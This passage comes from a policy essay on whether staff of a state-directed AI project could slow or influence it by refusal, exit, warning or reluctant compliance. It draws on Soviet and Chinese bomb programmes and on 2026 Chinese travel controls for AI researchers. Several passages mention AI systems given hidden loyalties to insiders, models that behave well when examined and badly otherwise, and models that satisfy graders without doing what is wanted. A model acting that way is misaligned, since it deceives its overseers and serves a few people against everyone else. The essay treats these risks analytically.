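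China also had the advantage that many of its scientists, including Deng and Yao, had chosen to come home from the West after the communists took power, so they had shown some willingness to serve the new state before anyone offered them secret work. Most Soviet physicists never had that choice, and Kapitsa, who did, wanted to keep his laboratory in Cambridge. This may explain some of the difference in enthusiasm. Obedience is also hard to separate from patriotism. Liao Tianli, a writer who has interviewed scientists from Plant 221, told Buckley and Wu that many felt they would do whatever Chairman Mao told them to.

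The states also differed in who could shield a scientist. Beria needed the physicists and had great power over the police, so he could settle a case like Altshuler's himself. Nie and Zhou needed the Chinese scientists just as much, but they did not command the people attacking them. The students who besieged the Defence Ministry answered to the radicals around Mao, Yao's killers belonged to a faction at his own ministry, and the two officers at Plant 221 answered to Lin Biao's allies. When Zhou put a scientist's name on a protection list, he had to rely on others to respect it.

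Mao could have stopped any of this, as Stalin stopped Beria from arresting Kapitsa. He did so for Plant 221 in May 1967, a few weeks before the hydrogen bomb test. The officers who arrived there in 1969 claimed to have the highest authority, and nobody in Beijing contradicted them for almost two years.

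## What the record implies for staff of an authoritarian AI project

China's government now restricts foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers, as Soviet officials once did with physicists. Most of these researchers work for private companies, so China does not yet have a full **authoritarian AI project**, meaning a leading AI development effort that a state directs and whose staff have no independent courts, press or unions to turn to. But the researchers already lack those protections, and the state has begun to treat some of them as it treats its nuclear scientists.

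### Travel controls on Chinese AI staff

Part of this control rests on a published regulation on leaving and entering the country. Premier Li Qiang signed it, and it took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives an English text. Under article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on technology exports, or similar rules, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Two other kinds of exit ban last between six months and three years, but this one has no set limit. The department must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, which officials could easily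 claim in a case about AI secrets.

Specialists disagree about how far article 4 reaches. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials need an actual violation and cannot bar someone from leaving the country merely because of his job or employer. They also write that the regulation does not create a new exit approval system. Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control (2026) thinks article 4 gives officials a clear legal basis for a ban wherever national security may be at risk, even if no one has broken an export rule.

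The wording of article 4 favours Song and Guan, but a violation may not be hard to find. They advise companies to check whether remote access to a system, or even a conversation, could count as sending controlled technology abroad. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator has assured ordinary travellers that the measures target illegal cross-border activity. But Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, pointed out in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how officials use the rules only once there are cases.

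The evidence for a separate requirement, to get approval before travelling, comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported on 26 May that some AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official permission for any trip abroad. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carried the report, the staff affected include company founders, researchers and executives. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers.

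On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need permission, even for short trips. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) repeats its sources' claim that the list of people covered will grow. Wu (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, notes that this is not a complete ban and may not apply to every specialist's family. Jeong (2026) also covered the story for South Korea's iNews24. All three relied on Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm its report. Article 4 does not cover relatives who have broken no rule, so if the report is right, officials must be using another power or informal pressure.

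| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI executives not to visit the United States | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Exit ban on two founders of the AI company Manus | Financial Times, citing three unnamed people |
| May 2026 | Approval for foreign travel by some staff of private AI firms | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Published regulation |
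| 28 September 2026 | Approval for travel by some executives' spouses and children | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people |

These measures seem intended to prevent leaks and poaching. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* gives data leaks, technology theft and the loss of talent as the reasons for the March 2025 advice. A Globe and Mail article, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), links the travel restrictions to fear that Western companies will hire away senior engineers.

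Officials were worried about companies like Manus, which began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's state planning agency called two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The government then ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

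None of these reports mentions a researcher who refused to work for the state. The controls would still make refusal harder, whatever their purpose, as Kapitsa's detention did in 1934.

### The argument that refusal could slow a project

Staff might hope to slow an authoritarian AI project by declining to help. For this to work, roughly five things have to be true:

1. The project needs these particular people.
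2. They can withhold effort without their superiors noticing.
3. Enough of them do it at the same time.
4. Replacements come too late to make up the loss.
5. Punishing them does not restore the work.

The argument does not always depend on all five. When someone refuses openly, detection stops mattering and punishment matters more. An irreplaceable person would not need anyone to join him. The argument also concerns only delay, and a state that loses six months may still get what it wanted.

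### Does the project need these people?

The Soviet project needed physicists as a group but could do without almost any one of them. Kapitsa left, and his departure probably did not delay the bomb. The strongest candidates for an indispensable individual are Sakharov in 1948 and Yu Min in 1965, each of whom had an idea that his government needed but did not know existed. By 1962 the Soviet government had other capable designers and could ignore Sakharov.

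Beria had no machine that could do a physicist's job, but AI models now do much of the coding at AI laboratories and a growing share of the research, so an authoritarian AI project can get more work out of fewer people. How much this weakens the staff's bargaining power depends on whether the models can replace people or still need them. Suppose, as an invented example, that models do 80 per cent of a laboratory's research and people do 20 per cent, and half the people stop. If the two kinds of work add up, output falls by 10 per cent. If every experiment needs a person to choose it and judge the result, output may fall by half, however many models are running. Real laboratories are presumably somewhere in between, and the loss from a walkout should shrink as models get better at choosing experiments.

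*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has needed many other people to cooperate, and that AI able to do those people's jobs would remove this check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about ordinary government. It argues that states look after their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' labour and taxes, and would have less reason to do so if AI supplied both the work and the wealth.

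These are forecasts, mostly about soldiers, officials and taxpayers. AI researchers may keep their leverage longer than those groups, since someone has to build and repair the systems that replace everyone else. But they are also building systems that can do AI research. Their protection therefore depends on the project still needing them, and it would be strongest early on, when they know least about what the project will become.

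Davidson and his co-authors also warn that a few insiders could give an AI system a hidden loyalty to themselves. A ruler who took this seriously would watch his AI staff more closely than Beria watched his theorists, because a disloyal physicist could sabotage a bomb but could not make it secretly obey him.

A project that is behind can also copy its rivals, and AI developers can do this more easily than Soviet designers could from stolen documents. They can send questions to a foreign model and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that the Chinese firm Moonshot sent Claude more than 23 million requests between May and July 2026. According to InternetUA, Anthropic counted another 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and the requests included users' conversations with the Chinese firms'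 own models. The figures do not show how much either firm gained from the answers.

Copying is most useful for catching up, because a project in the lead has nobody to copy from. Stolen thermonuclear ideas were little help to the Soviet Union once it had to find its own design.

The main reply to all this is that AI work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. An engineer might sense two days into a month-long training run that it is going wrong, but be unable to explain exactly how he knows. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies writes that when researchers stop crossing borders, "what stops moving is the tacit layer." Li was discussing migration, not refusal, but anyone who quit a laboratory would take the same kind of knowledge with them.

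The travel controls suggest that Chinese officials believe something like this, since they would hardly need a list of important individuals if they thought models or new graduates could replace them. But officials may care more about keeping these people away from American companies than about keeping them at work, and a list would serve either purpose.

### Could their superiors tell?

The Soviet police recorded Landau's opinions, but they had no way to list the ideas he kept to himself. An AI laboratory can keep a much fuller record of its researchers' work. Its software stores every change to the code with the author's name and the time, and its computers can log every experiment. A manager can have a model read all of this or repeat a researcher's work, which provides the kind of check Beria got from a second team, with less labour. He can also discover problems sooner, because a laboratory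 can often test a change to a model in days, while KB-11's designers worked for three years before their first test. An engineer who sabotaged the work would therefore be taking a greater risk than a theorist who deliberately submitted a bad integral in 1951.

It is still very hard to detect when a researcher withholds initiative. If he thinks of a better training method on the way home and keeps it to himself, there is no record of it in the log. He can also choose unpromising experiments. Most new ideas in machine learning fail even when researchers pursue them in good faith, so a month spent on a weak idea looks much like a month of bad luck.

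Managers who use models as inspectors also need people to set up the models and interpret what they find. Like Kurchatov's comparisons with stolen American data, these inspections would be a poor check on the few people who run them.

Staff of an authoritarian AI project can probably still hide a lack of enthusiasm, but not careless work. If they keep an idea to themselves, whether that matters depends on how soon someone else, or now perhaps an AI model, comes up with it.

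### Would enough of them act together?

Joint refusal seems to be the weakest part of the argument. The nearest thing to it in the Soviet or Chinese weapons programme was a strike by two German scientists at Obninsk, and both went to prison. People could be accused of disloyalty even for resigning together, as Landau's colleagues did in Kharkiv, or for belonging to a group of friends at China's Plant 221.

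People who would refuse together may still be unable to find one another. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would stop work if each could be sure that the other 29 would too. If asking a colleague is dangerous, all 30 may keep working indefinitely, each believing that he is almost alone. The state can therefore prevent a joint refusal without changing anyone's mind, just by making it risky to ask.

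AI staff can organise where conditions allow it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the company's board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. This was conditional withdrawal, since they wanted to keep building AI under a particular boss. They were able to sign an open letter, journalists reported it, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Staff of an authoritarian AI project would have no independent press, and those under exit control could not take a job abroad.

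The reported rule about families would also make refusal harder. A researcher might accept the end of his own career but not the risk that his daughter would lose permission to study abroad. Officials don't need to state the threat, because any parent whose child needs their approval can work it out. According to Wu, outsiders suspect the rule is meant to stop whole families from fleeing. Even if that is its main purpose, it would also help enforce discipline at work.

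Staff might also slow a project without coordinating. If a few hundred people separately decided to do only what they were told, there would be no ringleader to arrest. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, may have had a mild version of this in mind when he said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (quoted in Andrew Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). His remark was about retention, but a detained researcher who has lost interest in his work may be no more use than one who has left.

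It is uncertain how many staff under exit control would object to the work, or refuse it if they could. Sakharov and Yu gave their governments more than anyone had asked for, and Chinese researchers who see AI as a race with the United States could easily do the same.

### Would replacements come in time?

A refusal delays a project only until someone else does the work. Kurchatov had a substitute for Terletsky within about two months, but China could hardly have replaced Yu in 1965.

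China already has several companies building advanced models. If the state took charge of them, it could move people from one to another, as it did for the bomb. More researchers may also be returning to China. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving the United States because of uncertain funding, suspicion of China and larger research budgets at home.

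Recruiting foreigners is going less well, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that in 2025, 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States for every one person who had gone the other way. This is consistent with the exodus, because many Chinese researchers can remain in America even as the number going home each year rises. China therefore has a big pool of possible recruits abroad, if it can persuade them to return to a country they may have trouble leaving again.

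Travel controls could make that harder. Bloomberg's report in ThePrint suggests that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Officials cannot list a student as strategic talent until he has shown ability, so an able 22-year-old can leave fairly easily while his professor cannot. Similarly, young researchers in Novosibirsk have already given up hypersonics in response to the treason cases there.

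This kind of loss would affect a state slowly, so the value of fleeing early as a form of refusal depends heavily on how fast AI develops. If a laboratory needs another ten years to reach its goal, the students who leave now include people it would later have depended on, but if it needs only two, most of them would not have finished their doctorates in time to help. Faster development would also make each lost month more serious, although models can shorten the delay by helping a new employee understand a colleague's abandoned code.

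### Does punishment restore the work?

The premise about punishment is true of killing. It is often true of prison too, as the cases of the geneticist Timofeev-Resovsky and the hypersonics specialist Shiplyuk show.

A government may punish or threaten one person to keep the others working. Output at the Urals enrichment plant rose after Beria threatened its specialists with prison, though they could also hope for large rewards. Sentencing Riewe could not recover the calculations he would have done at Obninsk, but the authorities may have thought it worthwhile if it persuaded the other Germans there not to strike.

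States also have milder penalties that waste less talent. Removing Kapitsa without arresting him did the bomb project very little harm. An exit ban disrupts the employer's work even less, because the researcher can be back at his desk the next morning. He may resent the ban and work less well, but a manager would find it hard to tell.

But rulers do not always make this calculation. The officers who purged Plant 221 hoped to uncover spies and had no reason to care about production targets. A modern AI project could be harmed in the same way if the security service gained prestige from arrests while another ministry suffered the setbacks. Zhou's protection list shows that a powerful patron may not control the people making the arrests.

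If the state mistakenly arrested researchers it needed, the project would slow down even if the staff had not refused anything. This is an important exception to the idea that a government will protect people as long as it needs them. But a researcher could not sensibly count on such arrests to slow the project, since he might be one of those arrested.

### What frightened staff might not report

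Staff who cannot slow a project may still make its results worse by keeping quiet about problems they notice, even while they do their work and meet their deadlines.

Employees at Plant 221 had good reason to keep quiet about accidents. Investigators had treated earlier ones as sabotage, so anyone who reported another risked becoming a suspect. The dispute over the *sloyka* calculation ended better, because Landau's group reported the instability and Keldysh listened. If the group had kept quiet, the Soviet designers might have relied on a wrong number until the test.

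Beria was not a physicist, but he could see whether a bomb exploded with roughly the expected force. An official in charge of an AI project has no simple way to check for himself whether the system works as intended. It may behave well whenever its developers examine it, then badly in a situation they did not think of. It may also learn to satisfy the people grading it without doing what they want. The official therefore depends on staff who notice odd behaviour and are willing to report bad news.

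Reluctant compliance could be especially harmful in an AI project. Someone who does only what he is assigned will probably first neglect whatever nobody is measuring. He might improve a model's coding as promised but not investigate a strange answer in a safety test. The project would then finish on time with a less reliable system. An employee who withholds effort because he thinks advanced AI is dangerous could therefore be increasing that danger.

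Some people will object even when they are afraid. Tamm's group rejected Zeldovich's thermonuclear design, and Tupolev, while a prisoner, talked Beria out of a dive bomber. Both objections were about whether a weapon would do its job, which Beria had reason to want to know because Stalin would have blamed him for a failure. In his 1961 note to Khrushchev, Sakharov instead questioned whether the country should test its bombs at all, and Khrushchev lectured him for it over dinner.

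An engineer who warns a ruler that an AI system may not obey its owners is reporting a defect, and even a very selfish ruler should want to hear about it. An engineer who warns that nobody should hold so much power is questioning the purpose of the project. The safety warnings most likely to succeed in an authoritarian state are therefore those that make AI more obedient to the ruler. Acting on them could prevent an accident but also leave everyone else more firmly under his control.

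### Refusal, exit, warning and reluctant compliance

An employee who objects to the project has several options and can use more than one. The effects and drawbacks below are rough judgements based on the Soviet and Chinese cases, adjusted for what seems different about AI.

| Course | Historical example | Likely effect on the project | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The two Germans at Obninsk | Small, unless it comes early or others join | Anything from a lost career to prison |
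| Early exit | Gamow, who stayed abroad in 1933 | Permanent loss of one person's future work | Exile, with possible trouble for relatives and colleagues |
| Internal warning | Tamm's group on the first thermonuclear design | Large if leaders want the answer, otherwise slight | Usually low for technical criticism, higher for political objections |
| Reluctant compliance | Landau | Loss of ideas, of unknown value | Low if nobody notices, but the person still helps |

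The one advantage of open refusal is that other people can see it. A famous researcher who refused in public might show 30 silent colleagues that they were not alone. The state would try to prevent this by hiding the refusal or giving another reason for the researcher's disappearance, as the Soviet state did with Kapitsa and the oxygen machinery. Few AI engineers have Kapitsa's reputation abroad, so most would be closer to Riewe's position.

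Disguised refusal is safer than open refusal. Landau and Terletsky both declined politely, and neither suffered for it. But a good excuse hides the objection from colleagues as well as from the police, and a helpful substitute removes most of the delay. Refusing this way is a reasonable way to avoid complicity but a poor way to stop a project.

Leaving early denies a state more of someone's skill than anything else he can do, because the state also loses the ideas he has not had yet. But it can harm those who stay. Gamow's defection probably contributed to Kapitsa's detention a year later, and the sale of Manus seems to have increased Chinese officials' concern about losing talent. Someone who leaves may also strengthen a rival laboratory. He may not mind that if he objected to one government having the technology, but he has gained little if he thinks the race itself is the danger.

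Of these courses, only internal warning can improve the system as well as delay it. Its value depends on whether the scientist can reach someone with power, which most engineers cannot, and whether that person wants to hear the warning. It also gives a scientist a respectable reason to stay for years, as it did Sakharov.

Reluctant compliance is probably what most people would choose, because it requires the least of them. A senior researcher who suspects he has had an important idea might hinder the project more by keeping it to himself than by resigning, at least until someone else thinks of it. A junior engineer whose work a model can already do would make very little difference by holding back. His leaving would do the project little harm now, but more if he would have become important later. He would have to decide before he knew whether that was true, and before officials thought him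 important enough to need their permission to leave.
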